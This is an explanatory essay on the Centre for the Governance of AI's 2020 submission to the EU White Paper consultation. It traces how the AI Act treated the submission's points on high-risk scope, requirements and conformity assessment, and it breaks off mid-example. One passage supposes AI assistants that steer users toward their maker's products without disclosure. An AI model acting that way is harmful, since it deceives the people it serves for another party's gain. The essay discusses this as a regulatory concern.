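# GovAI's 2020 response to the European Commission's White Paper on AI

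## The White Paper, the consultation and GovAI's submission

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is a nine-page response to the European Union's first detailed plan for a law on artificial intelligence (AI). The centre, known as GovAI, was then a research group at the University of Oxford. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published the plan in February 2020 and invited comments from anyone interested. GovAI backed the plan. It agreed that binding rules should apply only to high-risk uses of AI and wanted independent checks on those uses before they reached the market. It made 16 recommendations: four on scope, two on requirements, three on compliance and enforcement, two on governance and five on international matters.

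The 16 recommendations are mild. Seven begin with "consider" or "explore", and in three more GovAI asks the Commission to support research. This makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the Commission took a given piece of advice, because it could have considered an idea, dropped it, and still done what GovAI asked.

### What the Commission proposed

In the EU, a white paper sets out policy options before a law is drafted. The European Commission published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020. It had two parts. The "ecosystem of excellence" covered research, skills and funding, and aimed to attract more than €20 billion of AI investment a year to the EU over the following decade. The "ecosystem of trust" outlined a law. GovAI commented mainly on that outline and on the international aspects of the plan.

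European law on discrimination, privacy, product safety and liability already applied to AI in 2020, but the Commission thought this law had gaps. Someone harmed by an opaque system may be unable to prove that anyone broke a rule. General EU safety law covered products but not services, and it was unclear whether software sold on its own counted as a product. Safety law also focused on risks present at the time of sale, while a machine-learning system can change after that. Some member states had started to act alone. Malta had a voluntary certification system, Denmark had a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", and Germany's Data Ethics Commission wanted five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban. The Commission worried that companies would face different rules in each country.

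Its answer was to regulate by risk, with one main category, "high-risk". An AI application would fall into the category if it met two cumulative criteria, meaning that it had to meet both:

- **The sector is risky.** The law would contain a complete list of sectors in which significant risks "can be expected to occur". The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector.
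- **The use is risky.** Within a listed sector, the particular use must also make significant risks likely. The Commission suggested judging this by the effect on people, for example whether the use could injure someone, change their legal position or affect them in ways they could not reasonably avoid.

The second criterion exists because plenty of software in high-risk sectors is harmless. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment-scheduling system. Healthcare would be on the list of high-risk sectors, but a flaw in the scheduling system would not normally pose enough danger to justify legislation, so the system would not count as high-risk.

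The Commission also wanted some uses to count as high-risk in any sector. It named recruitment and other uses that affect workers' rights, as well as remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance technology. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance in a public space by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. An AI application would therefore count as high-risk if it was a risky use in a risky sector or one of these exceptions.

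For applications inside the category, the European Commission listed six kinds of requirement:

- **Training data** should be broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination.
- **Records** of the data, the programming and the training methods should let an authority trace a bad decision back to its source.
- **Information** for the organisations that use a system should cover its purpose, its limits and its expected accuracy. People should also know when they are dealing with a machine.
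- **Robustness and accuracy** meant that a system should give reproducible results, cope with errors and resist attempts to manipulate it.
- **Human oversight** could take several forms. A person might have to approve every refusal of social security benefits before it took effect, or a driverless car might need a stop button.
- **Special rules** would apply to particular uses such as remote biometric identification.

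Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk, such as the developer or the organisation using the system. Companies outside the EU would also have to comply if they offered AI products or services inside it.

### How EU product law checks a product

To enforce these requirements, the Commission proposed conformity assessments, which the EU already uses for goods such as machines and medical devices. A company must use this procedure to show that such a product meets the legal requirements before selling it. A conformity assessment is called "prior" or "ex ante" when it happens before the product goes on sale or into use.

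The provider or an outside organisation may do the checking. The provider is the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under internal control, the provider tests its own product, compiles the technical documentation and signs a declaration that the product complies. Riskier products usually need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. A notified body may examine a specimen of the product (EU-type examination) or audit the company's quality management system. Public authorities can inspect products after sale in both cases, but under internal control nobody outside the company has to look at the product before it is sold.

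The European Commission wrote that an "objective, prior conformity assessment" would be necessary for high-risk AI. It could include testing, inspection or certification, and might cover the algorithms and the data sets used to develop them. The Commission noted that prior checks are poorly suited to some requirements, such as the duty to provide information, and that systems that keep learning may need repeated checks over their lifetime. A system that failed because of its training data might have to be retrained in the EU. The Commission said that member states' notified bodies "could" carry out the assessments and that independent assessment would increase trust. It leaned towards outside checks but did not commit to them. GovAI was firmer, arguing that self-assessment would be neither sufficient nor fair.

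AI applications outside the high-risk category would remain under existing law, but a company could volunteer to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set, and receive a quality label. The requirements would become binding once the company used the label. GovAI did not comment on this part of the plan.

### Who wrote the submission, and why GovAI wanted a law

The submission lists no authors, but GovAI's annual report credits Stefan Torges, Markus Anderljung and the GovAI team (GovAI, 2020). In 2020, GovAI was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Allan Dafoe directed GovAI, which had a core team of nine researchers, 21 affiliates and collaborators, and funding from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council. It left the university in 2021 and became an independent non-profit.

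Dafoe wrote in the annual report that AI governance would become "among the most important global issues", and much of the group's research that year concerned the decades ahead. Little of this outlook appears in the submission, which keeps to the vocabulary of product regulation. The word "superintelligent" occurs once, in the title of a paper cited in a footnote.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) made its case for regulation in a single paragraph. It argued that AI threatens people's safety and rights, and that good rules can reduce the threat. The rules would also help the industry, because accidents and misuse could destroy the public trust it depends on. GovAI cited the precedent of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. It wrote that the public reaction "contributed significantly" to the later slowdown of American nuclear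 power. Citing two Eurobarometer surveys, from 2017 and 2019, GovAI added that most Europeans already wanted careful management of AI and a policy response. It also warned that rules that were not proportionate and flexible could stifle the innovation that brings AI's benefits.

The Commission reasoned similarly, naming lack of trust as a main obstacle to the uptake of AI. The nuclear precedent is weaker than it looks. American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders for several years before the Three Mile Island accident, as building costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed, so the accident contributed to a decline that had already begun. The surveys show that people wanted something done, but not that they wanted this scheme. The argument from trust also works only if the rules prevent accidents. Prior checks can do that only if tests can find the dangerous faults, and GovAI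 thought the available methods were far from good enough, so it asked for research on them.

### What the Commission did with the responses

The consultation opened with the White Paper on 19 February 2020. The original deadline was 19 May, but the European Commission's results page for the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the closing date as 14 June. GovAI's response is dated only "June 2020". Respondents could fill in an online survey on support for AI in the economy, options for regulation, and safety and liability, and could also send a position paper. The Commission planned to analyse the answers, carry out an impact assessment (a comparison of the likely effects of different policy options) and then propose a law.

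More than 1,250 stakeholders commented on the White Paper, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021). The Commission then published a shorter outline of its options, which drew over 130 further comments.

Outside contractors did much of the reading. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 6,667 free-text answers to 18 survey questions and screened 408 position papers. The team came from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They took up to three central points from each position paper, without deciding the topics in advance. They then reread every paper for views on four set topics: the definition of AI, the costs of regulation, the institutions that should oversee it, and the requirements for high-risk systems.

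Because of the three-point limit, the counts are minimums. Renda and colleagues found that at least 52 papers addressed voluntary labels, of which at least 21 were sceptical and at least eight in favour, but more papers may have mentioned labels further down. If GovAI's response was among the 408, at most three of its 16 recommendations could have entered the count of main arguments. On the set topics, it had little to add beyond general agreement with the requirements, a view it shared with at least 23% of the papers.

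It is unclear whether anyone at the Commission used GovAI's response. In their chapter on the consultation, Renda and colleagues name neither GovAI nor the Future of Humanity Institute. That is weak evidence of neglect, because they quote only two respondents by name, OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce. The Excel file that accompanies the study would be a better place to check, because it briefly summarizes each position paper. The European Commission's description of the consultation, in the introduction to its impact assessment, gives totals and names no individual respondent.

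The contractors knew some of GovAI's research. Their overview of international AI standards drew on a 2019 report by Peter Cihon, which GovAI had published, and their reference list includes a 2019 essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Both works predate the White Paper, so citing them doesn't show whether the contractors used GovAI's submission.

None of this shows that the Commission acted on GovAI's advice in particular. Similarities between that advice and the final law would not show this either, because other respondents made some of the same points. For example, Renda and colleagues report that multiple stakeholders wanted the law to count risks to society as well as risks to individuals, which GovAI also requested.

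### From the proposal to the Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, ten months after the consultation closed. The main dates since then are these:

- **December 2023:** The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agree on the main terms.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, enters into force. Its duties start in stages, with most of those for high-risk systems due on 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later.
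- **November 2025:** The Commission proposes to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus, partly to delay the high-risk duties.
- **27 July 2026:** The Digital Omnibus enters into force.
- **2 December 2027:** The duties begin for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software.
- **2 August 2028:** The duties begin for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

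*The National Law Review* reported the two new dates in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The postponement came six days before the first large group of high-risk duties would have begun. As of December 2026, more than six years after GovAI commented on the requirements for high-risk systems, providers do not yet have to meet them.

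## Which AI applications count as high-risk

In the White Paper, the European Commission proposed that the high-risk duties apply to an AI application only if both its sector and its use are risky, with a few exceptions. The Centre for the Governance of AI called these criteria reasonable and recommended four changes. It wanted the Commission to define risk by both likelihood and severity, and to explain how to treat systems that work in many sectors. It also suggested that the Commission consider taking into account harm to public interests and the number of people who use a system.

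The Commission dropped the sector criterion in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and the final law has two routes into the high-risk category. The first, in Article 6(1), is for AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Such AI is high-risk if EU safety law requires an outside body to check the product. The second is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider mostly checks whether its product's use is on the list and does not have to estimate how risky the product is. The current wording of the Act is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

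Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk. The exemption covers systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare material for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, records its reasons and registers the system, and an authority can ask to see the reasons. The White Paper's second criterion was also meant to keep harmless software out of the high-risk category.

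### Rare catastrophes

The White Paper's criteria covered sectors where significant risks "can be expected to occur" and uses where they "are likely to arise". GovAI worried that this wording would leave out severe but improbable disasters, such as AI causing an accident at a nuclear power plant. It pointed to the EU's own 2015 method for assessing product risks, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

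Suppose one hypothetical AI system has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of injuring 50,000 people, and another has a 1-in-2 chance each year of injuring one person. Each causes an average of 0.5 injuries a year. Over 40 years, the second system will almost certainly hurt someone, while the first has about a 0.04% chance of ever doing so. A law that covers only likely harms would therefore cover only the second system.

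GovAI's definition would lead regulators to consider the first system, but it would not show which of the two is worse. Multiplying probability by severity gives the same result for both. A regulator who thinks 50,000 injuries at once are worse than 50,000 spread over many years has to give severity extra weight, and GovAI did not say how much.

GovAI may also have read the White Paper too strictly. The Commission wrote that *risks*, rather than accidents, could be expected, and a nuclear plant carries a risk even in a year without an accident. The Commission had also named energy as a risky sector and suggested judging uses by their impact, including the risk of injury or death. Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Response to the European Commission’s consultation on AI*, thought that the criteria already took account of both severity and likelihood. They gave nuclear plant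 operations as an example of a high-risk use, but they also described high-risk uses as those where severe harm is "so probable" that only outside checks can protect people. A reactor accident is too unlikely to fit that description, so GovAI had reason to ask for clearer wording.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, as GovAI wanted. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this definition. The European Parliament added it in 2023, and an EU regulation on product inspections had used almost the same words since 2019.

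The definition has little effect on which systems are high-risk, because lawmakers chose the listed uses directly. It matters mainly when a provider claims that its system poses no significant risk or when the Commission wants to add a use to the list. The rules on safety components matter more for GovAI's nuclear example. Annex III includes AI safety components in the supply of electricity. Under a paragraph that the Digital Omnibus added to Article 6, an AI system is a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety", however rarely it fails. AI that helps to control a reactor would therefore probably count as high-risk.

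The same amendment narrowed the category elsewhere by no longer counting AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, lawmakers explained that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk.

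### Systems that work in many sectors

A list of risky sectors works poorly for software that doesn't belong to a particular sector. GovAI gave AI cybersecurity tools and personal assistants as examples, and feared that such systems "might evade regulatory scrutiny" while posing more risk than software confined to one sector. It acknowledged that they were not yet common but expected them to become more so, citing GPT-3, AlphaZero and Agent57 as signs that AI was becoming more general.

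GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had announced weeks earlier, was the best of these examples. A single trained model could translate, answer questions and write simple code. AlphaZero and Agent57, both from DeepMind, were general in a weaker sense. Each used one learning method for many games, but DeepMind had to train it separately for each game.

The Commission could have replied that its criteria applied wherever a system was in use, so a cybersecurity tool would be in the healthcare sector when it protected a hospital but not when it protected a shoe shop. That would help the hospital and the shop, but a developer selling the same tool to both would still not know which standard to build it to. GovAI asked the Commission to clarify such cases but did not propose a rule. Belfield and colleagues proposed that suppliers of multi-purpose AI components should have to meet the high-risk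 requirements too.

Replacing sectors with listed uses solved part of the problem but created a new gap. Whether a system is on the list depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A program sold for sorting job applications has a listed purpose, but a language model that can do this and thousands of other things has none unless its provider gives it one. The Commission's proposal had no rules for such models.

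The Council and Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable. This chapter, Chapter V, covers models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model meets this test if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, roughly a thirtieth of that. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the model's size, test results and number of users.

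The threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the amount of computation before anyone uses the model. But it is a poor measure of danger, because better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less computation, and the harm a model does depends partly on what people use it for. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops.

In 2020, the Commission and GovAI both assumed that the law would regulate particular applications. But Chapter V of the AI Act regulates a model before anyone has chosen an application for it. Its duties began in August 2025, more than two years before those for the uses listed in Annex III.

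### Harm to society

GovAI pointed out that the European Commission's test for high risk mentioned only effects on individuals and companies, even though the White Paper said AI's impact should be considered "from the perspective of society as a whole". It gave the example of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which could damage public debate without clearly harming any one person or violating their rights.

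GovAI urged caution because it is hard to show that an algorithm caused a change in society. It wrote that many journalists had accused YouTube of recommending ever more radical videos, but that this accusation "has not held up on closer inspection". Its evidence was one 2019 study by Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev, who collected YouTube's recommendations without logging in. They therefore could not see what the site suggested to people with a viewing history, and their study was too limited to settle the question.

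GovAI wanted independent assessors to check high-risk systems before they reached the market, but it did not discuss effects that cannot be tested in advance. An assessor can test whether a diagnostic tool misses tumours, but no test before launch can show what a social media feed will do to a country's elections, because that depends on who joins and what they post.

The aims of the AI Act, set out in Article 1, include protecting democracy, the rule of law and the environment. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes AI intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. A feed intended to keep people watching is not on the list, even if it also sways voters. In 2023, the European Parliament voted to add the recommendation algorithms of the largest social media platforms, but the final law leaves them out.

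The Commission could still try to add them under Article 7, which lets it put new uses on the list within the eight existing areas, one of which includes democratic processes. But it would have to show a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that from uses already listed, so damage to public debate would not be enough on its own. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole", but it applies only to the most capable general-purpose models.

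A different law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, covers GovAI's example. It requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to public debate and elections. The platforms must consider how their recommendation algorithms contribute to these risks, then reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. Yearly assessment suits this kind of harm better than a check before launch because the platform and its auditors can study what has happened.

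### Counting users

The White Paper proposed judging "a given use" by its effect on the people concerned. GovAI argued that the total risk also matters, and that it grows with the number of users and how often they use the system.

Suppose one system causes a harm once in every 10 million uses, and people use it 5 million times a day. It causes about 183 harms a year. A second system causes the same kind of harm once in every 10,000 uses, but people use it only 300 times a week, so it causes about 1.6 harms a year. The first system is a thousand times safer per use but causes more than 100 times as much harm in total. A regulator who looked only at the risk per use would concentrate on the second system.

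GovAI wanted widely used systems to face more scrutiny, "all else being equal", and added that counting users could lighten the burden on small companies. The case for extra checks on widely used systems is stronger than the case for lighter checks on those with few users, because a system with few users can put each of them in greater danger than a popular one. If a low number of users could take a system out of the high-risk category, a patient at a small clinic would have less protection than a patient at a large hospital with the same software.

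Another problem is that a new product has no users when its provider has to decide whether it needs a prior assessment, so the provider must forecast how many it will have. In reply to a similar objection, GovAI argued that regulators already have to estimate the probability of harm, which is just as hard, and that they can correct their estimates later. This is a reasonable answer for a regulator who reviews a list every few years, but it is less helpful to a company whose product becomes popular after launch and might suddenly need an assessment.

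Like GovAI, Belfield and colleagues wanted the Commission to count both social harm and scale when deciding which applications are high-risk. They argued that a recommendation algorithm might not be high-risk with thousands of users but could be a serious risk to society with tens of millions. They also thought this approach could help small companies. GovAI's response cites a report that Belfield co-wrote.

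When the Commission considers adding a use to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses under Article 7(2), it must look at how widely people use such systems and whether the harm could affect many of them. Once a use such as recruitment is on the list, a program for it counts as high-risk whether it has ten customers or ten thousand.

The rules for general-purpose models are closer to what GovAI suggested. Under Annex XIII, the Commission can consider a model's reach and its number of registered end users when deciding whether it has systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Digital Services Act goes further and makes the number of users decisive.

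### Respondents who wanted a different scope

GovAI accepted that binding rules should apply only to high-risk uses. Respondents to the consultation's online survey were divided on this limit, with 42.5% in favour and 30.6% sceptical (Wahl, 2020). These figures do not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to take part.

The Open Society European Policy Institute argued in the Open Society Foundations' *Response to European Commission Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the law should cover more than high-risk uses. It also wanted to ban some uses of AI in policing, surveillance, immigration and social welfare, whereas GovAI recommended no bans.

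Others wanted more levels of risk, an idea GovAI mentioned only in a footnote. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels in 2019, ranging from no special rules to a ban. At the second level, developers would have duties such as publishing a risk assessment. At the third, authorities might have to approve a system before use, and at the fourth, a regulator could monitor it continuously. Belfield and colleagues recommended that the European Commission move towards this kind of scheme and noted that EU law already sorts medical devices into several classes. With only two categories, a small difference in risk can decide whether a company has many duties or almost none.

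The final law has four levels, according to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*. The Act bans nine practices, regulates high-risk systems, sets transparency rules for some others and leaves the rest alone. The bans include social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. They go beyond the White Paper and GovAI's response but fall well short of what the Open Society institute wanted. Most of the immigration and welfare uses that the Act covers are high-risk, so they are legal if they meet the requirements.

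### Problems with a fixed list

A list gives companies more certainty than a general test, but it fits the risks less closely. A program that only finds duplicate job applications may fall under the employment heading, and its provider must then document why it is exempt. Health software that is not a medical device and does not appear in Annex III is not subject to the high-risk duties, even if it could harm patients. The Act also leaves the requirements for AI in cars and aircraft largely to the safety laws for those vehicles, although the White Paper named transport as a risky sector.

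It is therefore doubtful that the Act is based on risk. The Commission acknowledged that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce when it prepared the proposal, and Parliament and the member states then bargained over which uses to include. A system's benefits also have almost no effect on its classification. They are one factor when the Commission considers adding a use to the list, but a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by showing that its product saves more lives than it endangers.

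The European Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on classification, with examples. It published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. As of early December 2026, the guidelines still appear to be a draft. They will not be binding, but national authorities are likely to start from them, so a company that departs from them will need good reasons.

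Both of GovAI's examples of multi-sector systems came up again in the consultation on the Commission's draft guidelines for classifying high-risk AI. The BSA, the software industry's lobby group, used its response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), to ask the Commission to confirm that ordinary cybersecurity tools are not high-risk, arguing that the extra duties would discourage companies from protecting themselves. A recital in the AI Act already supports part of this request by excluding components used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure.

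General-purpose systems, such as AI assistants, are harder to classify. BSA objected that the draft would make almost all of them high-risk. It wanted providers to be able to rule out high-risk uses in their contracts and terms of use. A customer who still used an assistant to screen job applicants would then become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties. BSA argued that the original developer often cannot see or control what customers do. But the customer may know little about how the model works or what data went into it, and a developer could avoid the duties with a contract term that it knows customers ignore.

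## What high-risk systems must satisfy and who checks them

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) agreed with the spirit of the White Paper's requirements for high-risk AI and suggested adding two, one for AI systems that react to each other and one for AI systems whose advice may favour their makers. GovAI differed more from the eventual AI Act on who should check compliance. It wanted an independent body to check a system before it went on sale, whereas the Act mostly leaves this to the provider.

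### Systems that react to each other

Programs that work well alone can cause harm when they interact, especially in what GovAI called "tightly coupled systems", where each program responds within moments to what the others do. Its example was the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost about a trillion dollars within minutes and then regained most of it.

The US market regulators described the sequence in a 2010 report that GovAI cited. An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's selling rate was set to 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the firm's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000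 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. People dispute how much the firm's program contributed to the crash, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with helping to cause it by placing fake orders.

A test of the selling program alone would probably have found nothing wrong, because the program sold at the rate its user had chosen. GovAI therefore wanted tests to reproduce the environment in which a system would work. A single provider would find that hard, because its competitors are unlikely to share their programs. A stock exchange or a regulator is better placed to do it.

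GovAI partly credited the recovery to "circuit breakers", the trading halts that US regulators introduced after the crash of 1987. This appears to be a mistake, because the market-wide halts required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%. A separate safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused futures trading for five seconds, after which futures prices began to recover. So a pause did help, but it was a feature of the market that rules for individual AI products would not have created.

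The AI Act has no special requirements for tightly coupled systems. Article 15(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers can use backups or fail-safe plans. The rule covers GovAI's concern in general terms, but it does not require providers to test their systems alongside others. Providers may test in real-world conditions before sale, and the Digital Omnibus extended this permission to more AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

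Article 15 also deals with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Suppose police use a program to decide where to patrol. Officers record more crime in the areas they patrol, and the program learns from those records and sends them back to the same areas. The provider must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. A model's outputs can also change the data it receives after it has stopped learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops in this broader sense, as one reason a model may receive data unlike its training data. Article 15's rule on feedback loops does not cover a model that no longer learns, but the provider must still design it to perform consistently throughout its life.

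Most of GovAI's examples fall outside the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Share-trading algorithms are not on the list of high-risk uses, although EU financial law has separate rules on testing them and on trading halts. GovAI also worried about irreversible failures in defence and cybersecurity, but the Act exempts AI used only for military purposes and generally does not treat ordinary cybersecurity tools as high-risk.

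### Advice that favours the maker

People increasingly ask AI for advice and may assume that the advice serves their interests. GovAI pointed out that the developer often has other interests. A virtual assistant might recommend its maker's product when a better one is available, and the user would be unlikely to notice. GovAI suggested requiring companies to disclose such conflicts of interest, for example by explaining how they make money from an application and labelling sponsored results.

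Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also covers deepfakes and the marking of AI-generated content. These rules began to apply in August 2026. An assistant can comply by making clear that it is a machine and still steer its user towards its maker's products.

The Digital Services Act comes closer, since it requires platforms to label advertisements and name the advertiser and, if different, whoever paid, according to the online guide *Advertising Transparency*. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations. According to the law firm Freshfields, the largest platforms and search engines must also offer a version of their recommendations that does not rely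 on profiling.

These duties leave out much of what GovAI had in mind. They apply to platforms that spread their users' information to the public, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines as "a potentially unlimited number of third parties". A private answer to one person probably does not count as public. An assistant that searches the web might qualify as a search engine, a possibility the Digital Omnibus allows for, but the duties to label advertisements and explain recommendations apply only to platforms. Even on a platform, a company's unpaid promotion of its own product is not legally an advertisement.

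The Digital Markets Act goes further than disclosure. It bans the largest technology companies from ranking their own products above rivals' products on services the Commission has designated, which can include virtual assistants. Assistants the Commission has not designated are subject to general consumer law, which bans misleading omissions but does not require a company to explain its business model.

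Disclosure may also do less than GovAI hoped. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

### Should companies assess themselves?

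GovAI argued that self-assessment "would not be sufficient or fair". It would be insufficient because some high-risk systems could cause a catastrophe, and unfair because it would burden small companies.

GovAI did not expand on the first reason, but it is a good one for the most dangerous systems. A company that assesses its own product has an interest in passing it. The threat of damages usually restrains companies, but it works poorly when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. The argument is much weaker for recruitment software, which the White Paper also classed as high-risk. GovAI partly conceded this in a footnote, writing that self-assessment might suit some levels if the scheme had more of them.

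The second reason is doubtful. A company that uses an outside assessor still has to test its product and prepare the documents, and must also pay the assessor. Independent assessment would be cheaper for a small company only if the assessor took over some of the work or the government covered the cost.

DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology trade association, used the same concern for small companies to argue the opposite, warning that they might be unable to afford repeated assessments. It wanted any new assessments to be self-assessments, and only for uses that could seriously harm health or safety. Existing sector regulators would stay in charge. Companies could also choose to have their development process certified to avoid a new assessment for each version of a product. This would suit software that changes every week, but a company can follow a good process and still produce a discriminatory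 program.

The Commission's consultation did not clearly show who respondents thought should check high-risk systems before sale, because the most popular answer did not specify this. According to the Commission's impact assessment, 62% of respondents favoured combining checks before sale with enforcement afterwards, while 28% chose external assessment before sale and 21% chose self-assessment. Respondents could choose several answers.

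The Commission chose self-assessment for most listed uses, and lawmakers kept this in the final Act. They explain in the European Commission's *Recital 125* that professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but the listed uses pose different risks, so it was appropriate to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". For example, a certifier may know how to check that a machine will not crush someone's hand, but not how to check that a program treats job applicants fairly. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission had also said that AI was a very innovative sector and that expertise in auditing it was only starting to build up.

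A shortage of qualified assessors is a reason to avoid making products queue for them, but it doesn't make self-assessment trustworthy, because a provider without good methods cannot show that its system is safe. Outside assessment has failed before. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French company PIP for years without discovering that PIP was filling breast implants with industrial silicone.

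Cost also mattered, though the estimates were made before anyone had to comply. For a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5% to 9% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. Providers need such a system even under internal control, so for a small company this expense could matter far more than the assessor's fee.

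### The routes in Article 43

Article 43 of the EU AI Act sets out who checks what, though the Digital Omnibus has since replaced parts of it. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, the provider uses internal control, which includes checking its own quality management system.

These seven areas include critical infrastructure, so an AI safety component for the electricity supply needs no outside assessment under this route. GovAI had wanted outside assessment mainly because of the risk of catastrophe. A nuclear plant would still need approval from its national nuclear regulator under other laws.

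The eighth area is biometrics. A provider can choose between internal control and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are officially recognised technical specifications, or if it follows common specifications, which the Commission can issue as a substitute. Otherwise it must use a notified body, which examines the technical documentation and audits the quality management system. A public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

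Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that the two routes also differ after the first assessment. A notified body returns to audit the provider and can test the system again, but internal control has no equivalent. They consider follow-up essential for systems that keep learning or whose workings are opaque, because a single inspection of such a system is inconclusive. Their description of the gap is correct, though all four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of outside assessors, and their profession would gain work from more independent assessment.

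AI in products such as medical devices and lifts goes through the assessment the product already needs, with the AI Act's requirements added. This avoids a second assessment, as DIGITALEUROPE wanted. But many of these procedures predate the Act and did not always include an audit of the company's quality management. The Commission proposed adding that audit through the Digital Omnibus. Jacobs and colleagues objected that the proposal would also have removed the Act's own checks of the technical documentation, so an assessor could in some cases have approved a company without examining its AI. The EU's final text added the audit and kept the documentation checks.

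Manufacturers can still avoid an outside assessment if their sector's law allows it and they have applied standards that cover all the AI requirements. Under the Act's classification rules, AI in some dangerous products is not high-risk at all, because the products need no outside assessment. This applies to most custom-made medical devices, even in the higher risk classes. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of this route. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

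A substantial modification requires a new assessment on any of these routes. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The provider therefore doesn't have to repeat the assessment every time the system updates itself, but how much this helps depends on how well the provider can predict what the system will learn.

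Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. It must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. Parliament or the Council can block the change. The Commission could therefore still adopt GovAI's position, but it cannot judge how well internal control works until providers have used it for some time.

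### A recruitment tool under both schemes

Suppose a company develops a program that ranks job applicants, and the program gives lower scores to people from one ethnic group because they tend to have attended different schools.

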